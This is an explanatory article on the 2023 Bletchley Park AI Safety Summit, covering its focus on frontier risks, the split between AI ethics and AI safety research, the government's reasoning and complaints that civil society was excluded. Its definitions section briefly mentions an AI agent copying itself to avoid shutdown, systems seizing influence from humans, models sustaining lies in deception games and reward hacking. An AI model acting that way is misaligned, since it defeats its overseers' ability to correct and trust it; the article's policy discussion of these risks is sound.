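# The 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit: its focus on frontier risks and the charge that civil society was shut out

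## The summit and the two kinds of worry about AI

The AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a country estate in Buckinghamshire, was the first global summit on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened it, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) organised it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. On the first day they agreed a non-binding text on AI risks, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). About 150 people attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society, meaning organisations outside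 government and business, here mainly unions, rights groups, charities and research institutes.

Ministers picked the site for its history. Britain's codebreakers, including Alan Turing, worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and used ten early computers, the Colossus machines, against the German Lorenz cipher. Bletchley Park (2023) noted in the week of the summit that several of them, including Jack Good and Donald Michie, later wrote at length about intelligent machines. National standing was also a factor. In the UK government's press release announcing the venue on 24 August 2023, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said the backdrop would "reaffirm our historic leadership" in overseeing new technologies.

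The government devoted the summit to the most advanced AI models and the disasters they might cause. In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, more than 100 unions, rights groups and experts objected that this focus marginalised the people AI was already harming. Their dispute with the government drew on an older one between two communities of researchers.

### Frontier AI, catastrophes and present harms

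The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event published on 25 September (the scope paper), set the summit's subject and limits. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In autumn 2023 that meant mainly large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to predict the next word, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, the models it covers change whenever a better one appears.

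The government also included a few narrow systems, meaning ones that do a single kind of task, if they had dangerous capabilities. Its example was a model for bioengineering. Because the government chose systems by what they might be able to do, and not by the harm they had already done, a program that sorts job applications would not qualify even if it sorted them unfairly.

The terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" describe the scale of a possible harm. A catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to very large loss of life or to social collapse, for instance by helping someone engineer a virus that kills millions. An existential risk is the extreme case, in which AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future, for instance by taking control of armies and economies and never giving it back. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) noted in the glossary of *Views on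 AI aren't binary — they're plural* that researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI use "existential" for human extinction, while those who study social harms also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

The terms "misuse" and "loss of control" describe what causes a harm. Misuse risk is harm by people who deliberately use AI to do it, such as a thief who has a chatbot write convincing emails to steal passwords. When the UK government published the summit's objectives on 4 September 2023, it gave the graver example of easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Loss-of-control risk is harm from advanced systems that do not act as their makers or users intend, such as an AI agent that copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down.

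The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023, describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, they hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. In the second, an AI system acts to gain influence and weaken human control, which it would need to be both disposed to do and able to do despite countermeasures. Officials added that catastrophic loss of control was still "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

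Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, unfair dismissal, surveillance and deepfake abuse. In one well-known case, an algorithm used in American health care referred Black patients for extra care less often than it should have.

These terms overlap because some describe how large a harm is, others how it comes about and others whether it has begun. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, is both misuse and a present harm. The UK government observed in the discussion paper that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", alignment being the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. "AI safety" had no agreed meaning either. In the scope paper, the UK government described it as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, whether to one person or to the whole world.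 That description covers unfair dismissal by an algorithm. Limiting this summit to frontier AI was a separate decision.

### Two communities of researchers

People who worked on these dangers in 2023 mostly belonged to one of two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were synonyms until 2022, when he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls Aaronson telling an audience that November that the two communities "despise each other".

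AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the sociology of science and technology, and the study of algorithmic bias. Its researchers examined systems already in use, such as face recognition, credit scoring, policing software and the automated management of workers. They asked who was harmed and who could be held to account. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety instead to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity unless people first worked out how to control it. Engineers later turned that worry into technical problems, such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, and scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise systems that outperform them. Effective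 altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, strongly influenced the direction of AI safety.

According to Bristow and colleagues, safety and ethics researchers disagreed mainly about how likely it was that someone would eventually build autonomous agents that nobody could control. Safety researchers generally thought this would happen if the technology kept developing. Ethics researchers thought it was negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. The two groups also had different values. Safety researchers tended to consider the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers gave priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. So even if they had agreed on the odds, they might still have disagreed about what to do first.

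The two fields also relied on different evidence. Ethics researchers gave the most weight to documented harm from systems already in use, shown by audits of algorithms, error rates that differed by skin colour, and the testimony of affected people. Safety researchers had no catastrophe to examine, so they relied on warning signs, many of which the UK government collected in its discussion paper. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55 million-fold in a decade, and performance improved predictably with it. In laboratories, systems had pursued goals their designers did not intend, and language models had kept up coherent lies in simple deception games. Safety researchers also argued more generally that a system with almost any goal could pursue it better with less human interference.

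Critics thought the chain of reasoning behind existential risk was too long. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that extinction by a rogue AI depends on dubious assumptions about the evolution of life, intelligence and society, whereas rigorous studies of actual harms had already been published. Safety researchers answered that their critics had no sound argument for dismissing the danger, and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee an AI system's goals. People who insist on recorded cases cannot act against a disaster before it happens, but acting on extrapolation may use scarce effort on one that was never coming.

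Later counts of published research give some idea of the gap. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It recorded the methods and evidence that the safety and ethics papers described in their abstracts, and a paper could count in several categories.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
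|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inspection of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The contrast is large, though most ethics papers used automated metrics too. The figures need some care because Silva and Oduro are open critics of AI safety and chose a narrow definition of it. Also, 1,862 of their 2,182 safety papers date from 2024 and 2025, so the table mostly describes the field as it grew after Bletchley. Their oddest finding is that only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects that made the field famous. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that safety researchers often publish new results as preprints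 and blog posts. A count of conference papers misses these, which may partly explain the low number.

The disagreement became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, called on AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Its letter drew over 30,000 signatures and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the critique, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

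On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. The company signatures strengthened a suspicion, already common in AI ethics, that talk of extinction advertises the power of a company's product and draws regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and pay.

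Many people fitted neither camp. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson took the safety of advanced AI seriously, but in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) they judged the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Two weeks after the summit, Lazar helped run a workshop at Stanford University that brought together safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

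Two studies found both division and overlap between AI ethics and AI safety research. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one field. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. This is a generous measure of belonging to both, since one keyword from the other field was enough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields shared problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but three quarters of the ethics papers in their collection and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

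It is unclear how much the two agendas competed. Ethics researchers feared that extreme risks would absorb the money and political attention that present harms needed, while some safety researchers denied that there was any such imbalance. More research on one need not mean less on the other, but time and places at the summit were limited, since it lasted two days and the government planned for only about 100 participants.

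### The forums that already dealt with AI

The government did not deny that present harms mattered. Its case for leaving them largely aside, in the scope paper, was that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with them. It named four bodies in particular, and the UK government described their work in its summary of the summit:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries, had issued a Recommendation on AI in 2019, which informed the principles of the larger G20 group, and was about to review it.
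- The Global Partnership on AI, an association of governments and experts, carried out applied research and practical projects, and was due to meet in India in December 2023.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, was negotiating a treaty between governments, the first on AI, that would cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies ran under Japan's presidency, had just produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

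Of the four, only the Council of Europe was writing a treaty. The Hiroshima code addressed the developers of advanced systems, as did the summit, so the division of labour was less clear than the government's case suggested.

The dispute over Bletchley Park raises two separate questions: what the summit should have covered and who should have taken part. A government could limit the agenda to frontier risks and still invite trade unionists and human-rights lawyers, or it could include discrimination but discuss it only with ministers and executives.

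## Spring to September 2023: why the government chose frontier risks

The British government set out its AI policy on 29 March 2023, when Michelle Donelan presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. The government had not yet announced a summit, and the paper included little about catastrophe. Ministers wanted Britain to lead the world in developing and using AI, and they thought that legislating too early would burden businesses, so they proposed neither a new law nor a new regulator. Existing bodies, such as those that oversee medicines and data protection, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to these principles later, "when parliamentary time allows", unless monitoring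 showed that the system worked without one.

Many of the dangers officials gave as examples were ones that critics later accused the summit of neglecting, such as lending software that offers different terms according to race or gender, deepfake pornography of real people, and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity it found on the internet. Existential risk came up once, according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, an autumn 2023 post by a researcher working with the group Convergence Analysis. It was an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central function in government should monitor. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, published a researcher's comment that the passage was encouraging.

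Within ten weeks Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety. As a first step, the government committed £100 million in April to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government made the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in such models, which was as much an industrial aim as a safety one.

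On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), recorded that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, according to the government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). The next day the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that he considered the white paper already out of date and that MPs in his own party were pressing him to host an annual international summit.

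The idea of a summit was already circulating when researchers and executives published their one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May. The statement gave the idea a public justification and made the government's existing policy look weak. The next day, Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) contrasted the warning with a government that was "keenly light touch". At about the same time, an adviser to the Prime Minister warned that AI could "kill many humans" within two years, according to a later report in The National (2023). ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers in those weeks as "in a state of panic".

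Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting President Joe Biden in Washington. In the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his office cited the experts' warning of the week before and the G7 countries' wish for a shared approach. It also argued that Britain could act "more quickly and agilely" outside the European Union. The release included endorsements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as news that the American data company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development.

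Over the summer Sunak appointed the people who would shape the summit. On 18 June he put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce, reporting directly to him and to the Technology Secretary (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had recently written a Financial Times article calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. His main task before the summit was now safety research, and the leading companies had promised early or priority access to their models for this work.

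On 10 August the government's press release *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* named two representatives to prepare the summit and negotiate with other countries. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people founding technology businesses, and had helped set up the taskforce. Jonathan Black had been a deputy national security adviser and represented Britain in G7 and G20 negotiations.

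The subject of the summit narrowed as these people settled in. In June the government planned to consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". In August it changed the wording to "especially at the frontier of development". By 4 September the focus was on risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, and on 25 September officials narrowed it to two risks. The government decided to hold the summit more than three months before it decided on these limits, and the two decisions may have had different causes.

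### The argument of the scope paper

In its scope paper, the government argued that models many times more powerful than existing ones might appear soon. Even their builders sometimes could not predict what such models would be able to do, and by default a wide range of people could obtain them, including some who wished to harm others. The government concluded that countries urgently needed to discuss the risks together.

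Officials had defined AI safety so broadly that it covered nearly all harms, so they then had to choose among them. They reasoned that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, or in a few specialised systems, and chose two categories: misuse, which here also covered interference with critical systems, and loss of control.

The summit's focus left out misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. The UK government wrote that it did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks", but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and each country's domestic policy, which in Britain chiefly meant the white paper. It wanted the summit to complement this work, not duplicate it. For people who wanted to discuss other topics, officials offered four preparatory events in October with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the industry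 body techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

Urgency is a reason to discuss frontier models, but it does not by itself explain why the government chose risks such as biological weapons over mass unemployment. Officials acknowledged that AI could cause the wider social harms "both at the frontier and not". If nobody can predict what next year's model will do, nobody can predict how many jobs it will replace or how convincing its false news reports will be. The case for excluding these harms rests almost entirely on the claim that somebody else was already dealing with them.

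The Convergence Analysis researcher found no mention of existential risk in the plan and thought this was a shame. Critics who described it as a plan for a summit about extinction therefore overstated what it said. But the plan covered the subject indirectly, because it included loss of control, which is the usual way AI is supposed to end humanity.

The text hardly changed in response to criticism. The government updated it on 31 October, the day after the open letter. An earlier PDF circulating that month, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, has the same two risks, the same five objectives and an identical passage on harms left to others. The later version adds a note that strong interest had led DSIT and its partners to hold extra events, with a link to their findings. It also changes the glossary's definition of AI from "products and services" to "software" and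 shortens the definition of narrow AI.

Sunak made the political version of the argument at the Royal Society on 26 October. The government had just published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) first listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then turned to humanity losing control of AI, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen.

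He argued for acting anyway because the unlikely outcome would be extremely serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it. He also objected that only the organisations building AI were testing its safety, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test models within government. The institute's remit was wider than the summit's, covering everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

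Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, objected in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, other experts said the government still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm already under way. Sunak could have answered Tarassenko that his case relied on no particular forecast, only on nobody knowing what the next models would do. But uncertainty of that kind is a poor guide to priorities, because it gives a government a reason to look into a danger without helping it decide how much attention to take from a known one.

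### What Clifford told MPs

Clifford gave a fuller explanation on 8 November, six days after the summit closed and two days before he left his post. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines DSIT's work, questioned him and Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies. The transcript is the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

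Clifford began with the rising cost of AI models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and its competitors to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion each. Spending more had so far produced more capable systems, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a new system would be able to do, particularly in specific fields. He could think of no comparable moment in his twelve years of investing in new technology. He said the world was in "the calm before the storm" when Sunak decided on the summit.

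Clifford's other reason was that he doubted companies' own testing would be enough for future models. OpenAI had spent six months examining GPT-4 before release, mostly with its own staff, and he thought this responsible. But in his view, companies did not know the most extreme biological and cyber threats well enough to test for them, whereas governments did. OpenAI had also been able to take its time because it then had no significant competitor in chatbots built on large language models. Each month spent testing its next model would be a month in which customers were not using it.

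This is a better argument than the one about duplication, because it identifies something that governments could do and companies could not. It also doesn't depend on AI systems turning against their makers. But it supports the half of the summit's agenda on misuse better than the half on loss of control. Security services knew a great deal about weapons and hostile states, which was useful for testing misuse. They knew much less about AI systems escaping human control, because most of the expertise on that subject was in universities, small research groups and the companies themselves.

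Clifford also defined safety more broadly than the scope paper had. Greg Clark, the committee's chair and a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied, and he pointed to a demonstration of class bias at the summit as evidence that the organisers had not excluded the subject. He rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks, saying that twelve months was a long time in AI. Mian called the split between civil society and technical organisations "massively oversold". Yet Clifford described the summit as focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and said that countries still disagreed about how far discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues.

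### Company access and effective altruism

Critics suspected that other interests had shaped the choice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit, and two of them, Hassabis and Amodei, endorsed it at the announcement. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), an investigation by a campaign group, examined the backgrounds of people in the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce and called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times (2023) published the investigation on 30 October, with a warning that private interests might have undue influence over an "elite group" at the centre of government strategy.

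Such an investigation can show that people had connections, but not how they used them. Few people understood the most advanced models in 2023, and many of those who did had worked for the companies or invested in them. The government took some precautions, including an agreement that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Sunak's own words are better evidence of industry influence. He told the Royal Society that leaders had to take these risks seriously partly because the biggest developers were warning of them. The companies were therefore a source of the agenda, though this does not show that they were insincere or that they gained by it.

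Clifford addressed the harsher charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He told the committee the summit's principle was that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". Very large corporations had to open their models to testing, and small firms did not. His answer addresses the fear that big companies would use safety rules to crush small competitors. It does less to address the fear that big companies would escape binding rules altogether, because the testing agreement was voluntary. Clifford told the same MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

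The suspicion about effective altruists was more specific. The Citizens counted several "adherents" of the movement in the taskforce. The taskforce's partners included ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities, the research group Redwood Research, and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, sat on its advisory board. Clifford was both the board's vice chair and Sunak's representative for the summit, an overlap the UK government presented as a sign of good coordination. When Hogarth appealed for staff in June, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum shared the appeal there in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, noting that Hogarth seemed to take existential risks seriously.

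The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, later made this part of a wider complaint. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, it argued that existential concerns "took center stage" in 2023 and often drew attention away from the material harms of corporate AI and from enforcing existing law. Its sources included a Politico article by Laurie Clarke about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans.

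Other facts fit this explanation badly. The taskforce also worked with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity consultancy, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can take part in decisions about technology. Its advisers included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The person who posted Hogarth's appeal had no link to him or the taskforce. Byline Times described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate. That practice is only one strand of the movement and has no bearing on AI policy.

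Some of the people most worried about extinction thought the government was doing too little about it. The Convergence Analysis researcher complained that the taskforce's report and the summit plans largely neglected extinction risk, and strongly disagreed with the Politico article. After the summit, in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, a GZERO Media commentator recalled the worry that Britain had leaned too far towards effective altruism, but found that the programme left plenty of room for discussion.

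The networks probably influenced the agenda more than the decision to hold a summit. Sunak announced the summit before he appointed Hogarth, and the agenda narrowed to misuse and loss of control afterwards, while safety specialists were joining the government. The specialists may have influenced that narrowing, but the order of events is equally consistent with the government first deciding to concentrate on frontier models and then recruiting people who knew about them.

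### Sunak's reputation and Britain's place in the world

Sunak had personal reasons to want a success. He had been Prime Minister for less than a year when he announced the summit, his party had to face an election by January 2025, and he gave the project much of his own time. At the Royal Society he called AI "one of the greatest tests of leadership we face" and promised to make "the right long-term decisions". The Conservative slogan behind him was "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". Before the event, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, that Sunak deserved credit for attempting global leadership despite criticism of the narrow guest list and the gloomy focus. In a second article, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged that Sunak could justifiably point to some successes.

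The prime minister's wish for a legacy may help explain why there was a summit, but it does little to explain the focus on frontier risks. He could also have earned a reputation by leading the world on AI's effects on discrimination or work. This motive is also hard to separate from the pressure his own MPs were applying in May.

Britain's search for a diplomatic role also helps explain the choice. On the day of the Washington announcement, ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Verdict (2023) reported that when journalists asked why America should listen to a "mid-sized" country, Sunak replied that Britain "happens to be a global leader" in the field. According to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat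 to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), he had wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of this work.

Britain had little prospect of leading on AI regulation in general. The European Union, which Britain had left, was well advanced with its own AI Act. One version of the British pitch was for a model less "draconian" than the European one and more stringent than anything in the United States. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) replied in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that a system of non-binding principles could "hardly be considered stringent at all". Britain had a better chance of leading on frontier safety, because no international meeting had yet made it the main subject, and because Britain had Google DeepMind in London, a funded taskforce and the promise of early access to models.

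Clifford's evidence fits well with the idea that Britain was looking for an unoccupied subject. He listed the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 as places where AI was already under discussion, and told MPs that organisers in the summer would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Cuéllar (2023) thought the strategy worked, and in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The government's stated reason, that other forums already covered discrimination, is also compatible with this idea, because Britain would gain less attention by covering it too.

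### Reluctance to regulate and the harms left to others

The government's case for leaving present harms out of the summit depended on real work to address them elsewhere. Britain did take part in such work abroad. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how Britain helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty, drawing in part on the Turing Institute's expertise. The work at home looked weaker when Clark's committee examined it on 8 November.

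Mian explained that the gap had been "on the safety side", so the government had invested there. It would rely on existing regulators to deal with harms that arise when organisations use AI. He said the Information Commissioner, for example, had explained how data protection law applied to AI and had already taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions. The competition authority had published a first report on foundation models, and the medicines regulator was working on AI in health care.

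Tracey Crouch, another Conservative, asked about the narrowly focused AI bill that the committee had recommended. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, had left it out the day before. Mian answered that ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. For the moment, the government was not even going ahead with the duty, anticipated in the white paper, to have due regard to the five principles. Clark pointed out that this was the last King's Speech of the Parliament and that the next chance to legislate would come in 2025.

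Clark then asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the necessary powers, and said the department would address that in its response to the white paper consultation. Clark also asked for the department's assessment of the Information Commissioner's powers, which Mian agreed to provide either in that response or in a letter. Clark said it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so fast and no regulator's powers needed adjusting. Mian replied that the law was changing, since Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Clark thought this proved the opposite, because only the regulators that happened to have a bill were getting new powers.

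Clark also raised the government's voluntary transparency standard, under which public bodies could publish how they used algorithms to help make decisions. This information can help people find out whether an algorithm is biased. Clark said that the standard had produced only six reports in more than a year and that the white paper had not mentioned it. Mian did not dispute the figure and accepted that there was more to do. He also confirmed that the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's own specialists on such questions, no longer existed. He thought its members had reached the end of their terms, and Clark replied that the normal course was to appoint new ones.

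The comparison with Washington was awkward because ministers had presented Britain as the leader. Biden had signed an executive order on AI the week before, and Kamala Harris had said in London that the new American safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators. When asked whether the British institute would do the same, Mian said it was slightly too early to give a definitive answer. Clark also read from draft American rules that would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Agencies would also report on uses of AI such as predicting reoffending, matching faces, deciding asylum cases, detecting cheating by students and screening tenants. The draft rules covered the government's own use of AI, so they would have done little about a private employer's software. Still, they dealt in detail with the harms that the scope paper had assigned to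 domestic policy, and Britain had no equivalent.

This supports the view that the government preferred frontier risks because they called for research and diplomacy, while present harms called for laws it did not want to pass. Sunak had said at the Royal Society that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Questioned afterwards, he added that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. On the summit's second day, the New Statesman described a strategy of using light regulation and public investment to attract AI companies' European headquarters, while trying to make Britain a world leader on regulating them.

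The timing supports this view only in part. Ministers had rejected early legislation in March, when their examples of harm were still biased loans and deepfakes, so they did not need a summit on frontier risks as an excuse. They did not propose a law for frontier models either. The policy also had some academic support. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the promise not to rush was "comforting", because rules based on perceived existential threats would be premature. He did, however, want action on fake news and fraud. Stephen Metcalfe, a member of Clark's committee, recalled a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology telling the committee that almost all the regulation AI needed already existed.

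Clifford made the most precise defence of the split. He suggested that outside the frontier, AI changed the scale of familiar problems but not their nature. A faked photograph of an MP posed the same problem whether a person or a machine had made it, and patients needed safe medicines whoever designed them. Regulators might need more staff and skills to cope with the volume, but not new powers. He said general-purpose AI was the exception, and the new institute could contribute something unique there. Clark conceded that Clifford might be right about the powers, but said the committee's view was that "it is worth checking that rather than assuming it".

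## October 2023: the guest list and the open letter

The UK government limited the summit to frontier AI and, in its scope paper, planned for around 100 participants because it wanted "a small and focused discussion". It would choose countries, academics, companies and civil-society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion favoured specialists in frontier models over people who knew how older systems were affecting employees or benefit claimants.

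Matt Clifford used the social network X to defend limiting the summit to about 100 attendees. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, he expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, heads of leading AI companies, academics and civil society. Bletchley Park was small, and he wanted a tighter meeting than the United Nations climate conferences. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but he said only companies "building the most powerful models" would get in. He wrote that the purpose was to scrutinise those companies, not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them.

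Ministers said little about which civil-society groups they might invite. When Michelle Donelan was asked whether she would invite any, her department replied that Britain looked forward to welcoming their representatives, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. About two weeks before the summit, The Citizens, the campaign group that had investigated the taskforce, pressed DSIT for the guest list. The department answered that it did not confirm attendees so far ahead and that this was "entirely normal", as Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reported.

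Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former leader of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, asked whether the summit would deal with AI that hires and fires people, watches them at work or discriminates against them. She also asked how workers would be heard there and whether ministers planned to invite the TUC. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, replied on 26 October, six days before the summit (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He wrote that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", but said the government took these risks extremely seriously. He thanked union representatives for their engagement and analysis so far and looked forward to more after the summit, but did not answer the question about inviting the TUC.

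Camrose treated the summit's subject as settling the guest list, but that subject did not rule out inviting unions or human-rights lawyers. Union members were already using chatbots built on frontier models at work, and a human-rights lawyer could have given useful advice on who should be allowed to test such models and publish the results.

### The events outside Bletchley Park

People without a place could take part in other ways. Donelan met a cross-section of civil-society groups in September, and the four official events that the scope paper had promised followed in October:

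- On 11 October the Alan Turing Institute discussed British strengths in AI safety and opportunities for international collaboration.
- On 12 October the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, discussed AI for the public good.
- On 17 October techUK discussed opportunities, risks and existing solutions.
- On 25 October the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, looked at safety risks across scientific disciplines.

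Tech Monitor presented the programme as a response to fears that large technology companies would shape the agenda. Donelan said she was determined to keep the public "informed and invested" (UKTN, *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit*, 2023). Anyone could question Clifford on X on 2 October and Donelan on LinkedIn two weeks later, or watch the summit's keynote speeches online.

Some of these events were more open than others. The British Academy described its official event as a private roundtable, so it brought in more specialists but not the public. The academy also held and filmed a free public discussion of AI and work, with speakers from business, civil society and academia (the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*).

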